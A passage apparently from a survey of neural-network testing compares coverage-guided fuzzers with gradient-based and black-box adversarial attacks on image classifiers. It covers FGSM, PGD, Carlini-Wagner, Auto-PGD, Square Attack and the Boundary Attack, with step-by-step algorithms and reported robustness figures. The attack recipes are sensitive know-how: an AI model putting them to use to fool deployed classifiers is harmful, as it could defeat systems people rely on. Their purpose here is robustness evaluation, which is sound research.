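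DeepHunter (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is closer to a conventional fuzzer. It mutates images at random, keeps batches of mutated images that increase coverage, and lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria. It flags a failure when the classifier no longer gives a mutated image the original's label. It therefore uses mutations that shouldn't change what a person recognises in the image: changes of contrast, brightness, blur and noise, and small shifts, rescalings, shears and rotations.

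A long chain of such changes could still ruin the picture, so DeepHunter limits them. Each image may undergo only one geometric change, but other changes may repeat within a pixel limit. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, each may have changed by any amount. Otherwise, no pixel may have changed by more than a fraction β of the full brightness range. The tester picks α and β, and the oracle is reliable only if those values keep the picture recognizable. These limits also allow a different set of changes than an L∞ budget does, so DeepHunter's failure counts are hard to compare with robust accuracy.

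### What coverage-guided fuzzing finds in networks

The strongest results for coverage guidance come from TensorFuzz, on faults other than ordinary misclassification. In the first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that made a network compute "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero. They trained an MNIST digit classifier to 98% validation accuracy, deliberately using a badly implemented loss that could cause numerical errors. No image in MNIST produced a NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all 10 of its runs, while random search found none in 10 runs of 100,000 samples each.

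Gradients don't obviously help here, because there is no measure of how close an ordinary number is to being NaN. Coverage may help because these errors often come from extreme activations, for example when a probability rounds to zero and the program takes its logarithm. A fuzzer that keeps inputs with unusual activations will tend to move towards such extremes. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment shows that coverage guidance can find numerical errors, but not how often real networks have them.

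The second experiment concerned quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers and cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then added noise to test images, keeping each within an L∞ distance of 0.4 from the original. For 70% of the images it tried, it found a noisy copy on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

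The case against gradients is weaker here. Rounding is most likely to change a label where two classes nearly tie, and a tester could use the 32-bit network's gradient to reach such a point and look for disagreements nearby. This could work even if the difference between the two versions' outputs, which comes only from rounding, has no useful gradient. The experiment didn't include a gradient-based search, so it shows only that coverage guidance beat unguided noise.

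It also shows that a coverage-guided fuzzer can sometimes reach adversarial examples. If both versions label the original image correctly and then disagree on a changed copy, at least one of them has misclassified the copy. The budget of 0.4 was generous, though. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 could turn every image into the same flat grey.

TensorFuzz's distance probably succeeds here because activations near the output carry some information about the margin. If the fuzzer tracks the logits, some inputs with new logits will have a lower margin than any before, and the fuzzer can approach the boundary in steps by keeping and mutating them. It will also spend time on inputs that are moving away from the boundary, or whose logits have changed in ways that don't affect the margin. A search that used the margin directly would avoid this wasted time.

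A third test used a language model that wrote text in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time. Odena and Goodfellow gave TensorFuzz and random search 24 hours each to find opening strings that made the model produce any of ten blacklisted words. TensorFuzz got six of the words and random search got one. Both also found openings that made the model repeat a word too many times, so finding that fault didn't require coverage guidance.

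### The case against neuron coverage

One objection is that neuron coverage is too easy to achieve. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result from Sun's group that 25 random MNIST test images activate close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. Nobody would consider a classifier well tested after 25 images, yet a fuzzer that started from them would have almost no neurons left to cover.

A stricter threshold makes coverage saturate more slowly. Pei and colleagues used one, and the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. But a stricter threshold also makes some neurons very hard to activate. For this reason, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers of the image networks when they timed how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% coverage. A coverage percentage can therefore depend as much on the threshold as on the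 tests.

Finer criteria may take longer to saturate, but Li and others argued in 2019 that structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide the input space. If nearly every region contains both correctly classified inputs and adversarial examples, one correct answer in a region is little evidence that the network classifies the rest of that region correctly.

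Dong's team tested directly whether coverage is linked to robustness. They trained 25 networks from four architecture families on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three gradient-based methods. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks. For each one, they measured coverage on the standard test set by several criteria and computed two estimates of robustness. One of these, the CLEVER score, estimates a lower bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example.

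Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29). A τ of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage had the lower score in about 64% of pairs of networks, compared with 50% by chance. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one, for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

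These figures compare different networks on the same test images, but a fuzzer works on one network, so the relevant question is whether inputs that add coverage are more useful than others. Dong's retraining results come closer to answering it. The team measured how much adversarial examples raised the test set's coverage and how much retraining on such examples raised the network's robustness. Larger gains in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness under any criterion, and for top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10 the correlation with the CLEVER score was negative. The robustness scores are only estimates, and some of the study's other correlations changed sign between architectures, so these results are better evidence that coverage is an unreliable signal than that it is a harmful one.

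A cleaner test is to add coverage to a search that already works and see whether the search improves. Yang and colleagues report that Harel-Canada and others did this in 2020 with PGD, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps. Adding a term that rewarded higher neuron coverage made PGD worse at generating adversarial examples.

DeepXplore reports a similar result. Pei and colleagues ran it three times on 2,000 MNIST images, with and without the coverage term. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argued that this was a good trade because the disagreements were more diverse, and because many trivial copies of one error can inflate a raw count. They are right about raw counts, but they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its seed, which rose by 7% to 30%.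 That increase shows that the changes were larger, which is a disadvantage under a perturbation budget, but it doesn't show that the errors had different causes.

Stricter coverage criteria can accompany better results, but it is hard to tell whether they cause them. In ten small MNIST networks, Sun and colleagues reached between 87% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 6% and 19% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. They generated these pairs with a linear-programming solver set to make the two inputs in each pair as similar as possible, which may explain the adversarial examples just as well as the coverage criterion does.

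### Fewer failures, but different ones

In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with PGD and found that DeepHunter exposed fewer failures. They also found that retraining on tests with higher coverage did not consistently improve a network. Two years later, Yang and colleagues confirmed both findings in a repeat of the study that added a set of satellite images, a larger network and a second gradient-based attack, the single-step FGSM. The gradient-based attacks produced significantly higher misclassification rates than the coverage-driven tests (p < 0.001).

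They also isolated the effect of coverage. They took the images that DeepHunter had randomly transformed and the network had misclassified, and split them by whether they activated any new neurons. They then retrained networks on each group and compared the results on 11 measures of quality. None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The extra coverage may still have helped, but any advantage was too small or too inconsistent for the test to detect.

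Yang's study also contains the best argument for keeping coverage-driven tools, which is that a tester who used only PGD would miss real weaknesses. The tools found failures that differed from those found by gradient-based attacks and that adversarial training with PGD or FGSM didn't repair. Accuracy on the coverage-driven tests was lower after such training than before (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't protect networks from the gradient-based attacks either.

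Yan and others had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while PGD only adjusts pixel values. Yang's team tested this by limiting DeepHunter to contrast, brightness, noise and direct pixel changes, and gradient-based training still didn't repair the failures. Rotation and blur therefore don't fully explain the result, but the two searches still allowed different changes. DeepHunter can change a small share of the pixels by any amount, whereas the gradient-based attacks could change CIFAR-10 pixels by at most 16/255, so training against those attacks may not protect a network against DeepHunter's changes.

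The different failures are thus more likely to come from DeepHunter's transformations than from its coverage criteria, especially since images that added coverage were no more useful for retraining than images that didn't. A tester who cares about rotation or contrast should test them, but doesn't need neuron coverage to do so. These tests address a different threat model and can't replace an attack within a small L∞ budget.

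### A faster fuzzer that uses gradients

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, returned to small perturbation budgets with a much faster fuzzer. It processes a whole batch of inputs at once, whereas older fuzzers of this kind mutate and check one input at a time, which wastes hardware built for parallel processing. Each item in the batch is a test problem with an image, the permitted range for each pixel value and the label that the network should keep. The fuzzer looks for violations, which are images within the permitted range that the network labels differently.

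They compared two versions of the fuzzer with a one-at-a-time baseline. The table shows the baseline and the version that sets a separate step size for each pixel value.

| Images | Search | Neuron coverage | Inputs per second | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One at a time | 100% | 79.6 | 19,229 |
| Traffic signs | Batch | 100% | 417.9 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | One at a time | 57% | 15.2 | 14,562 |
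| CIFAR-100 | Batch | 64% | 524.0 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | One at a time | 59% | 10.9 | 16,890 |
| TinyImageNet | Batch | 70% | 430.7 | 25,274 |

On traffic signs, the batch fuzzer and the baseline both reached 100% neuron coverage, yet the batch fuzzer found about four times as many violations, so coverage can't explain the difference. Once every neuron has fired, no input can add coverage, and the fuzzer gets feedback only from violations. Zhang and Sui attribute the gain mainly to speed and acknowledge that neuron coverage doesn't necessarily correlate with finding violations. The baseline was their own implementation of the approach behind DeepHunter, which has no official open-source version.

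The violation counts are also a poor measure of how robust the networks are. The traffic-sign benchmark has at most 45 test problems, so the batch fuzzer found more than 1,600 violations per problem on average. Robust accuracy would count each image only once, however many adversarial versions of it exist. The total is close to the number of inputs the fuzzer would generate in three 60-second runs, one per network, at the reported speed. This suggests it spent most of its time making new variants of images that the network already misclassified. Its reward system encourages this, since a violation adds 100 points to an input's priority and new coverage adds only 10.

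The mutations are only partly random. For each batch, the fuzzer selects one of three operators. Two add random noise and together have half the selection weight. The third, with the other half, is PGD or its single-step version, FGSM. Zhang and Sui kept these weights fixed in all their comparisons, so the results don't show how many violations the random operators would have found alone. The tool is at least partly a gradient-based attack inside a fuzzing loop, so its success is not evidence that coverage-guided random mutation can measure adversarial robustness.

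## How do gradient-based attacks find adversarial examples?

A gradient-based attack calculates how each input value affects the loss, then changes all the values in the directions that raise it. Random mutation doesn't use this information. Gradient-based attacks differ mainly in how far they move the input before recalculating the gradient and in the objective they optimise.

### What one backward pass provides

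A tester could measure how each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image affects the loss by nudging each value in turn and rerunning the network. This would take 3,073 runs, including one on the original image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, gets the same information from one forward run and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how a layer's inputs affect the loss from how its outputs do. It takes about as much computation as the forward run because it multiplies by the same weight matrix at each layer, only transposed.

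Testing a random mutation also takes one run, but it shows only the effect of that change. In the linear example, a single gradient would have replaced the roughly 1,300 tries made by the search with access to the margin.

The gradient is exact only for tiny changes to the input, though, so an attack that uses it over a longer distance depends on the network staying nearly linear over that distance.

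### FGSM: one signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, makes this assumption over the whole budget. Let L be the loss and g₁, …, gₙ the gradient at the original image x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, so the attack uses

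x′ = x + ε × sign(g),

and clips any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1. (For an L2 budget, the best step is along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.)

For a linear two-class classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of such a classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM also works well on ordinary neural networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy, which FGSM reduced to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

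### A step that jumps too far

FGSM can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Take a classifier with one input value, whose margin is

m(x) = 0.2 − x + x².

The original input is x = 0 and the budget is 1. At x = 0 the margin's slope is −1, so raising x lowers the margin. FGSM moves by the full budget to x = 1, where the margin is 0.2 − 1 + 1 = 0.2, the same as at x = 0, so the label doesn't change and the attack fails.

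Now the attack takes steps of 0.25 and recalculates the slope after each one. At x = 0.25 the margin is 0.0125, and the slope is still negative. At x = 0.5 the margin is −0.05, so the classifier gives the wrong label.

Every x between about 0.28 and 0.72 is an adversarial example, yet a tester who ran only FGSM would count this input as robust. Random guesses between −1 and 1 would have done better, succeeding about 22% of the time, because this input has only one value to vary.

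The same error occurs on a larger scale in real evaluations. Mądry's team used adversarial training to make a CIFAR-10 network more robust, then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM but 45.8% under an attack that took 20 smaller steps. So for at least 1,030 of the 10,000 test images, an adversarial example existed within the budget but FGSM did not find one.

### PGD: many steps and a projection

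The attack with smaller steps is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L∞ version it works like this:

1. Start at the original image or, more often, at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. If a value is more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
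5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. Then, if there is time, restart from another random point.

As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇L(xᵗ))).

An image counts as broken if any restart succeeds, so adding restarts can lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it.

The loss of a neural network has many local maxima within the budget, and PGD could get stuck at a poor one. To see how serious this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD.

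This is decent evidence that a few restarts are enough for the networks they examined, though they acknowledge that all the runs could have missed an isolated maximum. The conjecture is also about how well PGD maximises a given loss, and a high loss isn't quite the same as a wrong label.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the smallest change

PGD looks for any adversarial example within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the closest image with a chosen wrong label t. Like Szegedy's group, they minimised a sum of two terms,

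‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ),

but they replaced the usual loss with one based on the logits:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0).

The function f measures how far the score of class t is below the highest score. Once t has the highest score, f is zero and only the distance term matters, so the search moves the image back towards the original until t is only just the highest-scoring class. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and this one was the most effective.

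The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values changed the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance from the original image was within 5% of the smallest achieved with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

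The search also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If the objective clips them, the search can get stuck, because once a value is well past the limit, small changes to it have no effect. Its gradient is then zero, even if moving it back into range would help. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over wᵢ.

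A tester gets robust accuracy from such an attack by counting the correctly classified images whose closest adversarial example is more than ε away. One run gives robust accuracy for every ε, but the search for c makes it slow. Many evaluations take only the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack and maximise it with PGD. "CW" then usually means the loss maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ − Zᵧ, where y is the true class. This is the negative of the margin, and it is positive exactly when the image is misclassified.

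### Auto-PGD: an automatic step size and a loss without a scale

In the one-variable example, PGD with a step size of 1 would move from 0 to 1, where the slope is reversed, and then back to 0. It would repeat this forever, so more iterations would not help. With a step size of 0.5, its first step would reach x = 0.5, where the classifier gives a wrong label.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated this kind of correction. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of these holds:

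- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size wasn't halved at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving its step size, the attack resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first, then concentrates on a promising area. Each update keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

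Croce and Hein also changed the loss, because the usual one, cross-entropy, depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose the logits are 1,000 for the true class and 800 and 400 for two others. The class with logit 800 then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is therefore also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore a usable gradient without changing any predicted label.

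Their alternative, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, is

DLR(x, y) = −(Zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin, so the loss is positive only if the label is wrong. For logits of 1,000, 800 and 400 it equals −200/600, or −1/3, and it is still −1/3 if the logits are 10, 8 and 4. A targeted version uses Zᵧ − Zₜ as the numerator and Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2 as the denominator.

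Croce and Hein (2020) compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with DLR. The version of PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses therefore lowered average robust accuracy by more than four points, while replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by about one or two.

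### FAB: projecting onto a linearised boundary

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) also looks for the smallest change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced it for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. FAB builds on an earlier attack, DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, calculates the closest point on the resulting flat boundary, moves there and repeats.

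In the L2 norm, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the step from the current point is

−m(x) × ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂².

In the one-variable example, the margin at x = 0 is 0.2 and the slope is −1, so the first step moves x to 0.2. The margin there is 0.04 and the slope is −0.6, so the second step moves x to 0.267. A third step reaches 0.2762, very close to the boundary at 0.2764. These steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so a practical attack has to overshoot slightly to get a wrong label. FAB also accounts for the limits on pixel values when it projects, and it repeatedly pulls the search back towards the original image.

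FAB doesn't need a step size as PGD does, because the margin and its gradient determine how far to move. But the untargeted version considers the boundary with every other class, so it must compute a gradient for each logit at every step. This is practical with 10 classes but not with ImageNet's 1,000. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one chosen class, so the computation per target doesn't grow with the number of classes.

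### How much the settings matter

The network that Mądry's team released for CIFAR-10 is a good test case because Croce and Hein attacked it in many ways. Its clean accuracy is 87.14%. The table gives its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under plain PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/4 | Step size 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
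| Cross-entropy | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| CW | 45.98% | 45.82% | 47.47% |
| DLR | 46.49% | 46.30% | 48.13% |

The two smaller step sizes give nearly the same results, but the attack does 1.6 to 1.8 points worse with a step size of 2ε than with ε/4. A signed step of 2ε followed by projection moves a value to one end of its allowed range, wherever in that range it started. The attack therefore only jumps between corners of the allowed region and never tries the points between them. Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, improved on the best figure in each row by less than 0.3 points.

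Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses here, although it was the weakest on average across the 43 networks. A tester can't know in advance which loss will work best on a new network, but trying more than one takes little compute.

An untargeted attack tends to move toward the wrong class that looks closest, even if the search gets stuck on the way. A targeted attack can try each class separately. On this network, Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts left a robust accuracy of 46.03%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 44.28%, the lowest of any of these attacks. The same change lowered robust accuracy under FAB from 45.41% to 44.75%. Targeted DLR attacks did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually did worse on MNIST.

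Restarting Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for five runs instead of one, lowered the accuracy only from 44.75% to 44.56%. The number of steps matters more when it is small. In the original tests by Mądry and colleagues, their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

Restarts made more difference to their adversarially trained MNIST network, attacked at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. With twenty runs, it fell to 90.4% at 40 steps per run and 89.3% at 100 steps per run. The last attack takes 50 times as much computation as a single run of 40 steps and finds adversarial examples for another 3.9% of the test images.

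So for the CIFAR-10 network, a tester running 100 steps could make most of these choices badly and still be within about four points of the best result. This is partly because the network was trained on examples generated by PGD and its gradients are informative. Another CIFAR-10 defence, published by Zhang and Wang in 2019, had a robust accuracy of 62.03% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts, but 37.29% with the targeted DLR loss. Both attacks had full access to the gradients. A tester who stopped after the first would have overstated the network's robustness by almost 25 points, and misleading gradients can cause even larger errors.

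### Learning a gradient for an ordinary program

Fuzzers generally can't search this way because programs mostly lack useful gradients. As the input varies, coverage stays constant and then jumps. Its derivative is zero where coverage is constant and undefined at the jumps, so it gives no direction for changing the input to reach new code.

She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, tried to get around this with a neural network that imitates the program. Their fuzzer works as follows:

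1. It runs AFL for an hour to collect inputs, about 2,000 on average, and records which edges (jumps between pieces of code) each one covers.
2. It trains a small network to predict the covered edges from the bytes of the input. The network's outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so they have gradients.
3. It chooses an edge, computes the gradient of that output with respect to every byte, and picks the bytes with the largest gradients.
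4. It raises and lowers those bytes through their possible values, using the sign of the gradient for the direction, much as FGSM does.
5. It runs the real program on the results, keeps the inputs that reach new edges, and retrains the network on them.

NEUZZ uses the gradient mainly to choose which bytes to change. It tries up to 255 step sizes rather than relying on the gradient to determine how much to change them.

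In 24-hour runs, NEUZZ reached more new edges than AFL and four other fuzzers on all ten programs tested. Its lead over AFL was smallest on the compression library zlib (376 edges to 374) and largest on readelf, a tool that displays the contents of program files (4,942 to 746). NEUZZ also found 60 bugs, while AFL found 29.

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) couldn't reproduce this advantage in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*. They ran NEUZZ and several other fuzzers on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours each, and AFL achieved higher coverage than NEUZZ on 20 of them. In their own reimplementation of NEUZZ, the network predicted nearly the same edges for every input to an image library and missed the rare edges, which a fuzzer most needs help with.

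NEUZZ's developers replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) that mistakes in the re-evaluation had badly hurt their tool's performance. They said that it ran in a slow mode while its rivals ran in a fast one, part of it crashed, its training data came from too many different seed files, and the coverage count left out some of its output. With these problems fixed, NEUZZ covered 2% to 34% more edges than AFL on four programs, averaged over five runs.

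The reply casts serious doubt on the 20-to-3 result, but four programs are too few to restore the original claim. It compares NEUZZ only with AFL, although AFL++ had the highest coverage on ten of the 23 programs in the re-evaluation. It also doesn't answer Nicolae and colleagues' objection that NEUZZ trains its network only on edges that some input has already covered, so the network has no output, and hence no gradient, for code that no input has reached. An attacker with a classifier's weights doesn't have this problem, because the classifier has a logit for every wrong class from the start. The attacker also computes the gradient from the classifier itself instead of from a network trained to imitate it.

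## How do black-box attacks work, and how do they differ from fuzzing?

A black-box attacker doesn't have the classifier's weights, so they can't use backpropagation to find out how to change an input. They can instead use the gradient of a different model, the scores that the target outputs, or only the label that it predicts. Attacks that query the target for scores or labels resemble fuzzing because they run it on altered inputs and observe the outputs. But they use those outputs to judge how close an input is to a wrong label, rather than using coverage as feedback the way a fuzzer does.

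### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient-based attack on a substitute model and submits the result to the target. This can work because an altered image that fools one network often fools others, as Szegedy's group noticed.

The attacker usually trains the substitute on data like the target's. Without such data, the attacker can generate synthetic images, have the target label them and train on those labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that this method had worked for simple images such as handwritten digits but not yet for natural photographs. It also cites a result that images built to fool several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

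*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) notes that targeted attacks transfer less reliably. This is presumably because both models then have to make the same mistake. *ZOO* (2017) reports that its attack, which queries the target for scores, succeeds more often and makes smaller changes than an attack through a substitute.

When a transfer attack fails, the tester learns very little. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, tested a defence that passes each image through a cleaning network before classifying it. The defence had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. A transfer attack on ImageNet at 2/255, using the undefended classifier as the substitute, left accuracy at 75%, almost the same as with no attack. PGD on the cleaning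 network and classifier together reduced it to 0%. A longer transfer attack might not have lowered accuracy any further, because it would still have been optimising against the undefended classifier.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a score for each class, the attacker can measure the slope of the loss directly. Let eᵢ be a change of 1 to value i and 0 to all the others. Then, for a small h,

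gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h × eᵢ) − L(x − h × eᵢ)) / 2h.

This finite-difference estimate takes two queries per input value, or 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 for one full CIFAR-10 gradient. Twenty steps of PGD would take 122,880 queries. For a 299-by-299 colour image, one gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO estimates slopes this way and matches the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, but needs more iterations.

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for this purpose, changes all the values at once. The attacker draws k lists of Gaussian random numbers, u₁ to uₖ, and queries the target on each in both directions:

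g ≈ (1 / 2kσ) × Σ (L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ)) × uⱼ,

where σ sets the size of the changes. Each random change pulls the estimate towards itself if it raises the loss and away if it lowers it. On average, the result is the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss. The attacker uses its sign in PGD.

The estimate is poor when there are far fewer random directions than input values, but an attack can still succeed with it. For the earlier linear classifier, which has a margin of 20, an estimate from 300 random directions (600 queries) has the right sign for only about 62% of the input values. Moving every value by the full budget in the estimated direction still lowers the margin by about 24, which is enough to change the label.

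Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a randomly chosen target label for each of 1,000 images. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. An entire targeted attack therefore typically took about a fiftieth as many queries as estimating a single gradient by finite differences would have.

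Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), the method that Uesato's team used, is nearly the same, except that each random number is +1 or −1. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, SPSA reduced accuracy to 51% and PGD reduced it to 47%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap, with accuracy of 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, even though SPSA used 8,192 samples at each of 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries per image. Estimating a gradient thus takes much more computation than using a real one that works, and testers who have the weights use SPSA mainly to check whether the real gradients are misleading.

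### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradient estimation altogether. Their L∞ attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set every value in the square to either ε above or ε below the original, again at random.
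3. Query the target. If the margin has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2 with squares that gradually shrink, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack failed on 0.3% of correctly classified images for Inception v3 and on 0.0% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It needed an average of 197, 73 and 31 queries respectively. These attacks were untargeted, so the query counts aren't comparable with the 11,550 for NES.

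The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to square patches of the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole patch. With 3-by-3 filters, a 6-by-6 square completely covers 16 filter positions, while a 3-by-12 rectangle, which also has 36 pixels, covers 10.

Andriushchenko's team measured how much the shape matters on ResNet-50. When they scattered the changed pixels over the image and chose every sign independently, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401, but the failure rate stayed at 0.0%. The search therefore worked without squares, though it needed about five times as many queries. The crucial difference from random sampling is step 3, which lets each change build on the last.

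For VGG-16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Noise within a small budget is usually nearly harmless, but all the values in a stripe move together, so their effects can add up instead of cancelling. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns.

With enough queries, the attack also works on defended networks. On the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's team, 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each reduced robust accuracy to 88.25% at ε = 0.3. The best white-box attack at the time reduced it to 88.13%.

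### Attacks that see only the label

Decision-based attacks work on systems that return only a label. Around a typical correctly classified image, nearly every small change leaves the label unchanged, so queries there reveal almost nothing. At the decision boundary, about half of all small random changes flip the label, and each query shows which side of the boundary a point is on. The attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and move along the boundary towards the original.

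The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and his co-authors introduced, does this by trial and error:

1. Start from random noise that the target doesn't give the true label. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label becomes correct, reject the step.
3. Take a small step towards the original. If the label becomes correct, reject that step too.
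4. Repeat, adjusting the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. The median squared length of its changes was 1.3 times DeepFool's and less than half the Carlini-Wagner attack's. But it ran the network about 1.2 million times per image, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer queries are enough to find changes that people can hardly see.

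Much of that cost comes from throwing away rejected steps, which also carry information about the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them to estimate a gradient. The attack first does a binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find a point on the boundary. There it tries B small random changes δu₁ to δu_B and computes

(1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuⱼ) × uⱼ,

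where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. As δ shrinks, the expected value of this sum approaches the true direction of the gradient. The attack steps in that direction, away from the boundary on the wrong-label side, then does another binary search towards the original and repeats. B starts at 100 and grows as the attack proceeds.

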